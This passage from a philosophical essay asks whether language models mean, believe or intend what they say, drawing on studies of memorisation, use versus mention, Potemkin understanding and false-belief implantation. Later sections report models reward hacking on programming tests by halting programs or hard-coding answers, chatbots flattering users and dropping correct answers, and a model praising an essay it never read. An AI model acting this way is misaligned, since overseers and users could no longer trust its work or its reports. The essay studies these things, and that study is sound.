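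The condition is a good test of the view that words take their meaning from a shared history. A patient who learned to speak normally before falling ill acquired her words from people who used them, just as her neighbours did. If that were enough for meaning a word, she would still mean what she repeats. An externalist could say that her words still refer to the river although she isn't telling anyone about it. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the answer would depend on whether she selects the words from her stored vocabulary or only copies their sounds. A researcher could test this by giving her a sentence with a small grammatical mistake. If she corrected the mistake when she repeated the sentence, she would be using some knowledge of the language, even if she didn't understand the sentence.

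Echolalia is the repetition of other people's speech. Prizant and Duchan found in 1981 that it had communicative functions for autistic children. Suppose a girl's father asks "Do you want a biscuit?" each time he is about to give her one. When she would like a biscuit, she goes to him and says "Do you want a biscuit?" Taken literally, the question is whether he wants one, but she means that she does, and he understands her. The tourist didn't mean what his words meant, whereas the girl uses hers to convey something they don't literally mean.

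A child who uses a repeated sentence for a purpose may not understand its parts. A girl who repeats her father's "Do you want a biscuit?" when she wants one may treat the whole sentence as a single signal that brings biscuits, much as a parrot might use "hello" to bring visitors. She would give better evidence of understanding if she said "Do you want an apple?" when she wanted an apple, without having heard that sentence from her father. Likewise, for a trained bird such as Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex, we need to know whether it can use its words in situations that its trainer hasn't rehearsed with it.

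### Repeating a word and meaning it

We can now ask three of the four questions about these speakers. The other question, whether they produced tokens of the words, is open only for the patient with an isolated speech area.

| Speaker | Do the words carry their meaning? | Does the speaker mean something by them? | Does the speaker believe or intend what they express? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge's patient | yes | yes | yes, according to Burge |
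| Lisa, on "suns" | yes | yes | partly |
| Tourist reading the notice | yes | only that the guest should learn what it says | no |
| Sita, on the overheard "bat" | yes, but she may not know which | yes | she believes that her report is true |
| Bridegroom | yes | yes, a promise | yes, as far as he understands it |
| Patient with isolated speech area | disputed | no | no |
| Girl asking for a biscuit | yes, as a question to her father | yes, a request | she wants a biscuit herself |

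The four views mostly agree about the bridegroom and the tourist but disagree more about Lisa. An externalist would say that her "suns" already refers to suns, because she got the word from people who use it for them. An inferentialist would say that she has only begun to mean it, and an interpreter would credit her only with the belief that there are many things like the Sun. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that she has formed a new concept, as Lucy did when she read about Peano.

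A community also demands more understanding for some words than for others. Recanati reports Putnam's view that English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards to count as knowing the word "tiger", but don't have to be able to tell elms from beeches to count as knowing "elm". If Putnam is right, we can't find out how much Lisa needs to know about suns by studying Lisa alone.

A speaker can therefore repeat a word and mean it. To call her words a repetition is to say where they came from, and she may still be using them to promise, ask or inform. Speakers who copy nobody can also fail to mean what they say, like the man who said that the cucumbers in his fridge were courgettes. To show that a speaker is *only* repeating, we would have to show that the copying explains everything about how she uses the words, including when she says them, what she does if someone misunderstands and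 whether she can change them to suit a new situation.

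## Whether language models only repeat words

People who say that a language model only repeats words may mean any of three things: that it copies its text from what people have written, that it handles the forms of words without grasping their senses, or that it can talk about a word correctly, for example by defining it, but can't apply it. A system could have one of these failings without the others. Someone who sorts sentences in an unknown language by their spelling deals only with the forms of words but isn't copying anything. A pupil who has memorised the definition of "synecdoche" may understand every word of the definition and still be unable to find a synecdoche in Cicero.

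### How much do models copy?

To find out whether a model has memorised a book, researchers can give it the beginning of a passage and see whether it continues as the book does. One measure looks at the next fifty pieces of text. If the model's weights are public, researchers don't have to wait for the right continuation to turn up, because they can calculate its probability:

*P*(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀,

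where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th piece after all the earlier ones. If every piece had a probability of 0.5, the whole passage would come out about once in a quadrillion attempts. If every piece had a probability of 0.99, it would come out about 60% of the time. So unless anybody could continue the passage, as they could a count from one to fifty, a high probability is good evidence that the model has memorised it.

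*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The results varied widely across both. The 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books, and all of some. Models from different companies had also memorised some of the same passages, possibly because many other sources repeat them.

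Exact matching misses a copy with one word changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore also counts continuations within five small edits of the original. In one example, the measured probability of the exact text was zero, but that of a near copy was 0.86. Larger versions of Llama 2 generally copied more than smaller ones, and copied *The Great Gatsby* much more than Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

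Commercial assistants can copy at length too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers obtained nearly the exact text of two whole books, *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More often, a model reproduced part of a book's first chapter and then departed from the text. The researchers call their results a loose lower bound on how much of these books the models had memorised, and they don't rank the assistants.

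These experiments were attempts to make models copy, so they don't measure how much of an ordinary reply is copied. One could estimate that by splitting a reply into runs of words and looking for each run in the training text. Nearly all the individual words would be there, as would most pairs, but probably far fewer runs of ten. So how new a reply is depends on the run length one chooses. One also needs the training text, and OpenAI, for example, hasn't published the details of GPT-4's.

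Researchers can also study novelty by controlling everything a network sees in training. Millière and Buckner describe a test called SCAN, in which a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (JUMP JUMP). The researchers keep some combinations of familiar words out of the training set and test the network on those. Early networks did badly. Many later ones, of the same general type as language models, got good or perfect scores, though often only after researchers had adjusted their design or training. These results show that such networks can do more than look up stored answers, but not that a chatbot did so in any given reply.

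### New sentences and copied ones

A system can produce new sentences without understanding anything. For example, suppose a program has a template with ten gaps and fills each gap with one of five suitable words, chosen at random. It can produce nearly ten million sentences, most of which nobody has ever written.

Copying a sentence also doesn't make it meaningless. A lock-keeper who says "The river is rising" means what he says, even though many people have used the same sentence before him. If a user asks an assistant how *1984* begins, the assistant has to copy the book's opening to answer correctly.

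Copying matters more as a problem for testing. Millière and Buckner compare a model that has seen the questions in a test to a student who has found the answer key online. The student's answers are still meaningful and correct, but we learn little from them about what he understands. This is a serious worry because networks like these can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when researchers have assigned the labels at random, so that there is no principle to learn. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming at first that a language model is a Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up all its answers, and then seeing whether the evidence refutes this. They think it does, because models can also combine patterns flexibly to produce something new.

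### Form without sense, or sense without form

A parrot can reproduce the form of a word very well. A language model's grasp of form is stranger, because it receives text in pieces that often don't match letters or meaningful parts of words. GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Numbers can be split just as oddly. GPT-3 received 940 as one piece but 941 as "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think such splitting largely explains why these models could struggle with arithmetic.

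Suppose someone asks how many times the letter "s" occurs in "metaphysics". A person can look at the word and count two, whereas a model has to rely on what it learned about spelling in training. It may be able to write the letters out before counting them. Still, it could discuss metaphysics sensibly and get the count wrong. That would be the reverse of the parrot's situation, so a spelling mistake would be odd proof that a model handles only the forms of words.

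The same applies to rhyme. "Though" rhymes with "sew" but not with "cough", despite the spelling. A system that has learned only from text has to work out how words sound from what people write about them and how poets rhyme them.

A model's failure to draw simple conclusions from words would be better evidence that it lacks their senses. One such failure is the "reversal curse": a model that has learned in training that A is B often fails to learn that B is A. If someone knows that the Thames is the river that runs through Oxford and Reading, we expect him to be able to name the river when given the two places. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the text in front of them. So they seem to grasp that the relation works both ways, and the difficulty lies in how training stores facts. People have a milder version of this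 problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

*Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that models do worse on some tasks when the required output is an unlikely piece of text. Models that write out their reasoning do much better on these tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the output is. This counts against the view that they simply follow the rule, because a rule applies just as well when the answer is unusual. The overview concludes that models combine a nearly human mastery of form with an understanding in use that is "real but uneven". That seems fair, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they handle only forms.

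### Can models tell use from mention?

A system that reacted only to the forms of words would treat a harmful claim the same way as a rebuttal that repeats it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using pairs of texts. In each pair, one text states something hateful or false, and the other is counterspeech, a reply that challenges it. For example, one post says that a Covid vaccine is really gene therapy, and the reply says that this is inaccurate. In 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the two texts averaged 3.4 words.

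Gligorić and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a definition of use and mention and asked them to classify each text.

| Model | Mentions taken for uses (hate speech) | Mentions taken for uses (misinformation) | Uses taken for mentions (hate speech) | Uses taken for mentions (misinformation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18% | 34% | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7% | 8% | 20% | 50% |
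| GPT-4 | 20% | 23% | 4% | 4% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it misclassified about a fifth of the mentions as uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely made that mistake, but only because it labelled text as a mention so readily, and it missed half of the actual misinformation.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models whether each text was hateful or misinforming, which is closer to what a moderator has to decide. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. Across both kinds, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies whose mentions it had mistaken for uses, compared with 5% of those it had classified correctly. This suggests that confusing mention with use leads to censorship, although some replies may be hard to read and cause both mistakes.

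GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and about 10% of the rest, even though quotation marks show that the words are someone else's. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that this is because people who quote word for word tend to be quoting more severe language. Models also made more mistakes when a reply contained words such as "mRNA", and fewer when it disagreed bluntly, with words such as "fake" or "lying". These patterns suggest that the models relied heavily on particular words.

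To reduce these errors, the researchers explained in the prompt that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples, and had GPT-4 decide whether the language was used or mentioned before it judged the text. GPT-4 then wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies to hate speech, down from 8.9%, and 4.2% of replies to misinformation, down from 10.2%. It also caught slightly less of the real hate speech (78%, down from 80%) and misinformation (90%, down from 92%). GPT-4 could therefore distinguish use from mention much more reliably when it was asked to.

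Many of these "mentions" are, strictly speaking, uses. Someone who writes "your claim that the vaccine is gene therapy is inaccurate" is talking about the vaccine, not the word "vaccine". She doesn't assert that the vaccine is gene therapy, just as someone who says "If it rains, the match is off" doesn't assert that it is raining. The models were therefore often wrong about who was asserting what. An inferentialist should find that more worrying than a mistake about quotation, because part of understanding a sentence is knowing that a person who calls it false is not committed to it.

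### Later tests of the same ability

No published study seems to have retested newer models on the same texts. The closest results come from tests based on HateCheck, a set of short statements that each probe one possible weakness in a hate speech detector. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three fairly small open models on it, with different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. The definition affected how well the models did, but its effect varied from model to model. So explaining a distinction in the prompt may not help every model as it helped GPT-4.

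*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) included stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, and tested them in eight languages and varieties spoken in Southeast Asia. Models without special training for the task did well on explicit threats and slurs, but did worst on statements that quote or refer to hate speech to condemn it. The problem therefore remained in 2026, though the results can't be compared directly with those of the English study because the languages differ.

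Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, show that a test of this kind can easily mislead. They examined a collection of comments in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in which the slurs had been replaced with placeholders. A rule that flagged every comment containing a placeholder got a perfect score, because only the misogynistic comments contained one. They then built 163 pairs of sentences that such a rule couldn't sort, and gave credit only for getting both sentences in a pair right. On the 72 pairs that contained slurs, the best simple classifier got 82%.

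A leading language model, which the researchers don't name, got every test item right. But it had already been exposed to the test's design, and the researchers hadn't yet run the test independently, so they rightly treat the score as an upper limit. Their main example also has a problem. They count a sentence that translates as "She was called [slur]" as a use of the slur, and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" as a mention. Both sentences report what somebody calls a woman, but only the second condemns it, so a classifier could get this pair right by detecting condemnation, without distinguishing use from mention.

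Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the speaker uses the word rather than mentioning it, and whether it is an insult depends on who says it to whom. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems, including GPT-4o, on 300 social media posts that members of the relevant communities had judged. No system reliably matched their judgments. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the systems' justifications more than their decisions.

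This result is weaker evidence against the remedy that worked on GPT-4 than it seems, because Chance and Chang supplied only definitions and explanations, while the earlier remedy included examples and a set order of steps. Their task also depends more on information that a single post may not contain. A person given the same definitions but unfamiliar with the community might do badly too.

### Stating a definition and applying it

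The models that Chance and Chang tested could repeat a definition in their justifications without judging any better. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues designed an experiment to study this gap. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

The first example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a four-line poem rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly. When it then had to write in the scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, but when asked about the result, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. A person might give any one of these responses, but it would be strange for someone who could explain the scheme and hear that the words didn't rhyme to have made that mistake.

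Mancoridis and colleagues make the point more generally, using mathematics. For each possible example *x* of a concept, let *f*(*x*) be 1 if someone counts it as an example and 0 if not, and let *f*\* be the correct way of doing this. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if anyone who interprets the concept in a human way and agrees with *f*\* on *S* also agrees with it everywhere else. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not everywhere. If models can have Potemkin understanding, an exam that works for people may not work for them.

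The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to apply it.

| Task | Failure score, all models | Lowest score | Highest score | Answers wrong, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) | about 28% |
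| Produce an example under given conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) | 40% |

The score of 0.55 on the first task means the models were right about 72% of the time, which is still poor for anyone who has just defined the concept. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1.

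In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, in fewer than one in fifty. But consistent answers can still be wrong. When models wrote more questions on topics where they had already answered correctly, answered them and then graded the answers, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. On the same test, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected its own answer.

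### How strong is the evidence for Potemkins?

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the study, but some of its assumptions are open to question, most importantly that a person who can define a concept can apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give people the same tasks and measure how often they failed. Pupils sometimes recite definitions they can't apply, which is why Turing's examiner asks further questions.

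Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this. They agree that a student who can only state the quadratic formula may not understand it, so they also tried a stricter test, in which a model passed the keystone only if it had also classified some examples correctly. This was only slightly better at predicting whether the model would get ten further examples right. This strong result shows that the gap doesn't depend entirely on treating a definition as enough to pass the keystone.

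Another problem is the choice of concepts. Twelve of the 32 are literary, and several of these, such as the haiku, slant rhyme and the anapest, depend on syllables, sounds or stress. A model that failed on them might have the concept but lack a reliable way of telling how words sound. This explanation doesn't apply to game theory, where a computer program could check many of the answers. The psychological cases are less clear-cut. For example, models had to judge whether the author of a Reddit post was showing "naive cynicism", and the majority view of three experts counted as correct. A sensible person who had defined the term perfectly might disagree with them.

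Developers have since released stronger models than the seven in the main experiment, so the percentages may no longer apply to leading systems. But the same general pattern appears in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which concerns the ability to work out what other people think. A model might correctly answer that a shopper hasn't noticed that a carton is empty, for instance, but still predict that she will put it back. On a set of questions called SimpleToM, models were between 21 and 72 percentage points better at identifying what someone knew or believed than at using this to predict or judge what the person did. A Llama model correctly answered 99% of the questions about mental states but only 28% of the applied questions.

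On a second set, OpenToM, the gap between stating and applying was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at stating. Researchers could also recover part of the lost performance by intervening. These results make it unlikely that one general barrier separates what models can state from what they can apply. GPT-4 similarly did far better with counterspeech once the prompt specified which distinction to apply.

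### What the results mean for the four views

These experiments matter most to inferentialists, who think that meaning a word is largely knowing what follows from it. A model that defines "slant rhyme" and then misclassifies examples has mastered one of the concept's connections but not others. Brandom requires a speaker to master only some of them, so the failures don't show that the model means nothing by the term, but they do count against giving it full credit for a good definition. They also suggest asking about one concept at a time, since a model may grasp "zero-sum game" well and "anapest" poorly.

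An interpretationist can use the same results, because an interpreter has to make sense of a model's definitions and applications together. If a model defines a term correctly and then contradicts itself, saying it has the concept doesn't help much in predicting what it will do next.

The results matter less to an externalist. Burge's patient thought he had arthritis in his thigh, but he was still talking about arthritis. Similarly, if a model's use of "haiku" descends in the right way from people who used the word for haikus, the word still refers to haikus even if the model writes a bad one. The studies of copying are more relevant because they show that some of a model's text comes almost unchanged from a particular author. A memorised page of *1984* has a history much like that of a photocopy. The history of a new sentence about Orwell is more complicated, and externalists disagree about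 whether it is the right kind. Measuring how many words the sentence shares with earlier texts won't settle this disagreement, which is about how the model came to produce those words.

The results have very little bearing on whether words need a speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that a model had passed all of these tests and still deny that it intended to say anything. Failure would not prove them right either, because a person who misreads a rebuttal as an attack, or writes a haiku with too many syllables, still has intentions. A more relevant experiment would be to look for a state inside the model that represents what it is about to say, then change that state and see whether the words change with it.

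## From meaningful words to beliefs and intentions

Suppose a chatbot writes "The river is rising" and the sentence means exactly what it would if a lock-keeper had written it. Whether we can also say that the chatbot thinks the river is rising and wants somebody to know depends on what made the sentence meaningful.

Stone and Stojnić think a system can produce meaningful words without having a mind, and they call meaning "a low bar". Grindrod agrees, but for a different reason. He separates theories of how words get their meaning from theories of how mental states get theirs. He thinks a system whose inner states are about nothing could still produce words about Birmingham, because it can rely on a language that people have already made meaningful.

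Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that words need intentions behind them to be meaningful. They would accept the inference from a meaningful sentence to a mind, but they deny that the chatbot's sentence is meaningful. Someone who was sure that it was meaningful could accept their premise about intentions and conclude that the chatbot has intentions. An interpretationist does not infer beliefs from meanings or meanings from beliefs, because on this view an interpreter assigns both together.

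Even on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, meaningful words would show only that the speaker has beliefs about what words mean and how other people will understand them. A lock-keeper who is lying about the river has all of those beliefs. An interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly sincere, but not that he is sincere about the river today. So none of these views lets us conclude from the fact that a sentence is meaningful that whoever produced it believes it.

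Some sentences are defective if they have a meaning but no mind behind them. In the conversation with Amanda Guinzburg, ChatGPT called one of her essays "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Stone and Stojnić point out that a speaker who calls an essay stunning normally expresses her own judgement and implies that she has read it. They take the compliment to be meaningful but refuse to endorse it, because they doubt that a chatbot has any aesthetic judgements to share.

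### Producing a sentence, treating it as true and relying on it

A man standing by a frozen lake can say that the ice will hold, stick to this when a friend doubts it, and walk out onto the ice. He would normally do all three or none. But if he argued for an hour that the ice was safe and then walked home round the shore, we would doubt that he believed what he said.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for similar gaps in language models by giving them false beliefs. A model that sets an oven to 350°F for a cake may have learned the number from any of many recipes. If researchers have trained it to accept that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, they can trace how it uses that claim.

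They worked mainly with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and 24 false facts, usually one at a time. For each fact, they gave a language model a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true. The model used it to write a large and varied set of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method, called synthetic document finetuning, with two others. The first stated the fact in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, directly alters the weights linking a subject to an answer.

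If a model accepts that cakes need 450°F, this should affect more than its cake recipes. So the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, since oven temperature affects how long an oven lasts. Finetuned models generally used the false fact in all three kinds of task. One that had been finetuned on a false law of gravity even applied it when estimating how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But models that were only given the fact in their instructions did much the same, while direct editing worked badly.

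Finetuned models and instructed models responded differently when the researchers challenged the false claim they had been given. The researchers told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the mistake in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Models that had got the claim from their instructions often abandoned it. Finetuned models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model by citing details from the invented documents. An employee who follows a manual she thinks is wrong will also apply it in new situations, but she will drop it when someone asks what she really thinks.

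How well finetuning worked depended on how plausible the false fact was to begin with.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Withstood challenges? | Could a strict internal test tell it from known truths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About events after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | usually | no |
| About recent events that the training text covers | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | usually | in two cases out of five |
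| Technical, and plausible at first sight | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually | yes |
| Contrary to basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | yes |

The last column comes from tests of the vectors inside the network. A model that acts as if something were true might still represent it differently from things it has learned in the ordinary way. To find out, researchers train a probe, a simple formula that takes the vector *h* for a statement and gives a probability that the statement is true:

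*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Researchers fit both to statements they know to be true or false. *w* defines a direction, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies.

Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe to general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe mostly classed the falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. This happened with both finetuning and instructions, except for the most blatant falsehoods. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones and added 20 true facts that they hadn't implanted. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested it on the remaining one. This probe could use any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of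 the falsehoods, but missed all those about later events and three of the five about recent ones.

A probe that can pick out an implanted fact may not be detecting disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the strict probes relied partly on features connected with how normal a statement is, and their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. But the probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which is more worrying because supposing something is different from believing it.

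The results look a little clearer than they were, because another language model graded the answers and the researchers left out ambiguous ones. The finetuned models also sometimes contradicted themselves. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. An interpreter would find it hard to say what this model believed about gravity, though people may also act on a superstition they know is false.

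A deeper limitation is that Slocum and colleagues compare implanted facts with the model's ordinary knowledge. They can show that a model treats the claim that cakes bake at 450°F as it treats the claim that Paris is the capital of France, but this won't persuade someone who doubts that the model has any beliefs. For an interpretationist, though, a claim has most of what makes something a belief if the model applies it in unfamiliar tasks and defends it against objections.

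### Believing something and going along with it

Finetuning a model for every false fact is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appeared in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on invented documents about many different facts, each preceded by the fact it assumed. They then gave the model facts that were not in its training data.

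Before this training, the model already answered in line with many of the facts, but it almost always attributed them to the prompt, with phrases such as "the provided facts state that". It resembled Sperber's pupil Lisa, who accepts that there are millions of "suns" because her teacher says so. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer as showing belief only if the model relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt, even in the reasoning it wrote before answering. On simple questions, the model met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

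But the new beliefs were weaker than those that came from finetuning on a single fact. In one test, a model given the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas had to answer questions that assumed the truth, such as which ferries offer the best view of the New York skyline. In another, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. In both tests, models finetuned on a single fact stuck to it more often.

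Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model directly for acting on a fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests but, as they acknowledge, made those scores harder to trust, because the model might have learned to omit its source without believing the fact any more than before. A lawyer can train a witness to stop saying "I was told that", which makes the testimony sound more like first-hand knowledge without adding to what the witness knows.

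For this reason they also looked inside the network, using a method called the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues had published in July 2026. Normally only the vector at the last layer determines which words come next. The lens multiplies the vector *h* at a middle layer by a table of numbers *J*, which estimates how changes in *h* would affect the final vector. It then lists the words that the result would favour. This can reveal content that a model doesn't mention in its answer.

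Sutradhar and Roger counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. They came up often when the original model processed text based on a false fact in its prompt, and rarely when the trained model did. That suggests the trained model wasn't internally marking the fact as false. But Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe had classed falsehoods as true even when a model had only read them in its instructions and gave them up under pressure. The two methods measure different things, and it is not obvious that either measures belief. By "believes", Sutradhar and Roger mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. They don't make even that claim about facts concerning the model's own situation, where it may just be acting in line with what it has been told.

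They also found that a model finetuned on one false fact with the older method became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. Their own model kept most of this ability. A person who comes to believe something false about cakes doesn't usually become less sure which rivers are real. Some of what looks like a firm new belief may therefore be a greater tendency to accept invented things as real.

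Beliefs also affect what people learn from later experience. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a belief implanted in a model does the same. They trained a model on documents that presented cheating on programming tests as a helpful way to expose flaws in the tests. The model appeared to accept this, since it spoke well of cheating, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debate. They then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, but a prompt saying that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this. The documents did not prevent it, and the model behaved worse than one not trained on them.

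Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, and they suggest that the documents may have strengthened a link the model already had between cheating and bad behaviour. An opinion about cheating is also rather different from a belief about ovens. When they used documents to create a new link, between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning, the effects of later training did follow that link. So a model can pass the behavioural tests for a belief even though the belief doesn't guide what it learns next, at least when the belief conflicts with something the model learned earlier.

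### What would make the belief about cakes?

Even if a model passes all of these tests for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, we still need a reason to think the state behind its answers is about cakes. A model trained on English\*, whose words have very different meanings from those of English, could have the same internal states and pass corresponding tests about something else.

Grindrod discusses an answer that the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière proposed in 2023. On their account, a state inside a system is about something in the world if it meets two conditions.

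1. There is a causal link that carries information from the thing to the state.
2. The system has, because of its history, a function that concerns the thing.

The second condition is meant to explain how a state can be wrong. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, because evolution shaped its eyes, brain and tongue for catching flies. Without that history, the frog would only be responding to small dark things, and nothing would make the dirt the wrong target.

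Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models easily meet the first condition. A model is linked to Birmingham through texts by people who had dealings with the city, but we are also linked to Aristotle through texts. The second condition is harder to meet. In its main training, a model only has to predict missing words, and Patrick Butlin objected in 2021 that this task concerns only relations between words, though he has since revised his view. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to agree about models with no other training, but they suggest three ways in which a model could acquire a function concerning the world.

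The main one is training on people's ratings. If raters approve of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and mark down "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the program adjusts the weights to make the first answer more likely. The model then gives that answer partly because it matched the facts, just as the frog's tongue works as it does partly because it caught flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a few worked examples in a prompt could set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next word, and that a model could learn such standards from text in limited areas such as games. GPT-4, for instance, could play noughts and crosses without anyone explaining the rules.

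Grindrod objects that later training is too marginal to turn states that aren't about anything into states that are. GPT-3 was already impressive before finetuning, and such performance is what makes us ask whether these systems mean anything. He also imagines training a model on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably become just as good at predicting text.

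The imaginary language supports Butlin's original point about prediction, but it doesn't count against the argument from ratings, since nobody could rate sentences for truth in a language whose words refer to nothing. The amount of training also seems to be the wrong thing to measure. A trainer might teach a dog in a few afternoons to bark when it smells gas. Evolution took millions of years to produce the dog's nose, but the bark gets its function of warning about gas from those few afternoons.

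A more serious difficulty is that raters reward what they think is true, and also what they like, rather than truth itself. Stone and Stojnić cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that many chatbots backed away from correct answers when users challenged them and repeated users' misconceptions. We would expect this if training had partly given the chatbots the function of pleasing people. Automatic checks have the same weakness. In Jose and Stastny's programming tasks, models learned to pass tests by stopping the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into the code. In the same way, if a biologist fed frogs whenever they hit a black dot, and only the well-fed ones bred, hitting dots might eventually become the function of their descendants' tongues.

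So the function that further training gives a model probably varies with the subject. Where raters know the facts and have no stake in what they are, as with capital cities, accuracy explains well why some answers won approval. Where raters are judging a user's own essay, flattery may be the better explanation. If developers instead scored a system on whether a lock gate closed before a flood, there would be a stronger case that its states were about the river than there is that a model's states are about capital cities or the essay.

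### Scores and commitments

Stone and Stojnić's doubts about intentions also start from this later training. It rewards texts regardless of the point they convey, and Stone and Stojnić see nothing in it that corresponds to the commitment an intention involves.

The philosopher Michael Bratman and others have argued that people commit to decisions in this way because they have limited time to think. Someone who has made a decision may miss a better option, but she can plan her other choices around that decision. A system that only aims for the highest score has no obvious reason to commit to a decision in this way.

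Stone and Stojnić also argue that a speaker who means something in Grice's sense aims to change a particular listener's mind, but the score reflects the combined preferences of paid raters, not what the current user believes or wants to know. In their view, extra instructions or search results don't help, because these constrain the reply without making the system better at recognising what the user needs to know.

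This argument shows that nobody put communicative intentions into the training goal, but not that training failed to produce them. Evolution selects animals only by how many descendants they leave, yet it has produced animals that make plans and keep to them, presumably because planning helped them reproduce. To find out whether training has done something similar, we would need to know how a trained network arrives at its replies.

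Some behaviour looks a little like commitment. When Slocum and colleagues examined the written reasoning of finetuned models, they found that the models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached about an implanted fact, whether true or false. Early conclusions therefore limit what comes after. But a person with an intention can also reconsider it when there is good reason to, and these models stuck to their conclusions even when instructed to look for contradictions. This may be inertia rather than commitment.

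### From planning a word to telling someone something

Better evidence would be a state inside the network that stands for something the model has not yet written and shapes what it writes until then. Rhyming verse is a good place to look, because a poet often has to choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Suppose a model has written a line ending in "night". Before it begins the next line, researchers find a state that stands for "light". They replace it with one that stands for "kite", and the model writes a quite different line that ends naturally in "kite".

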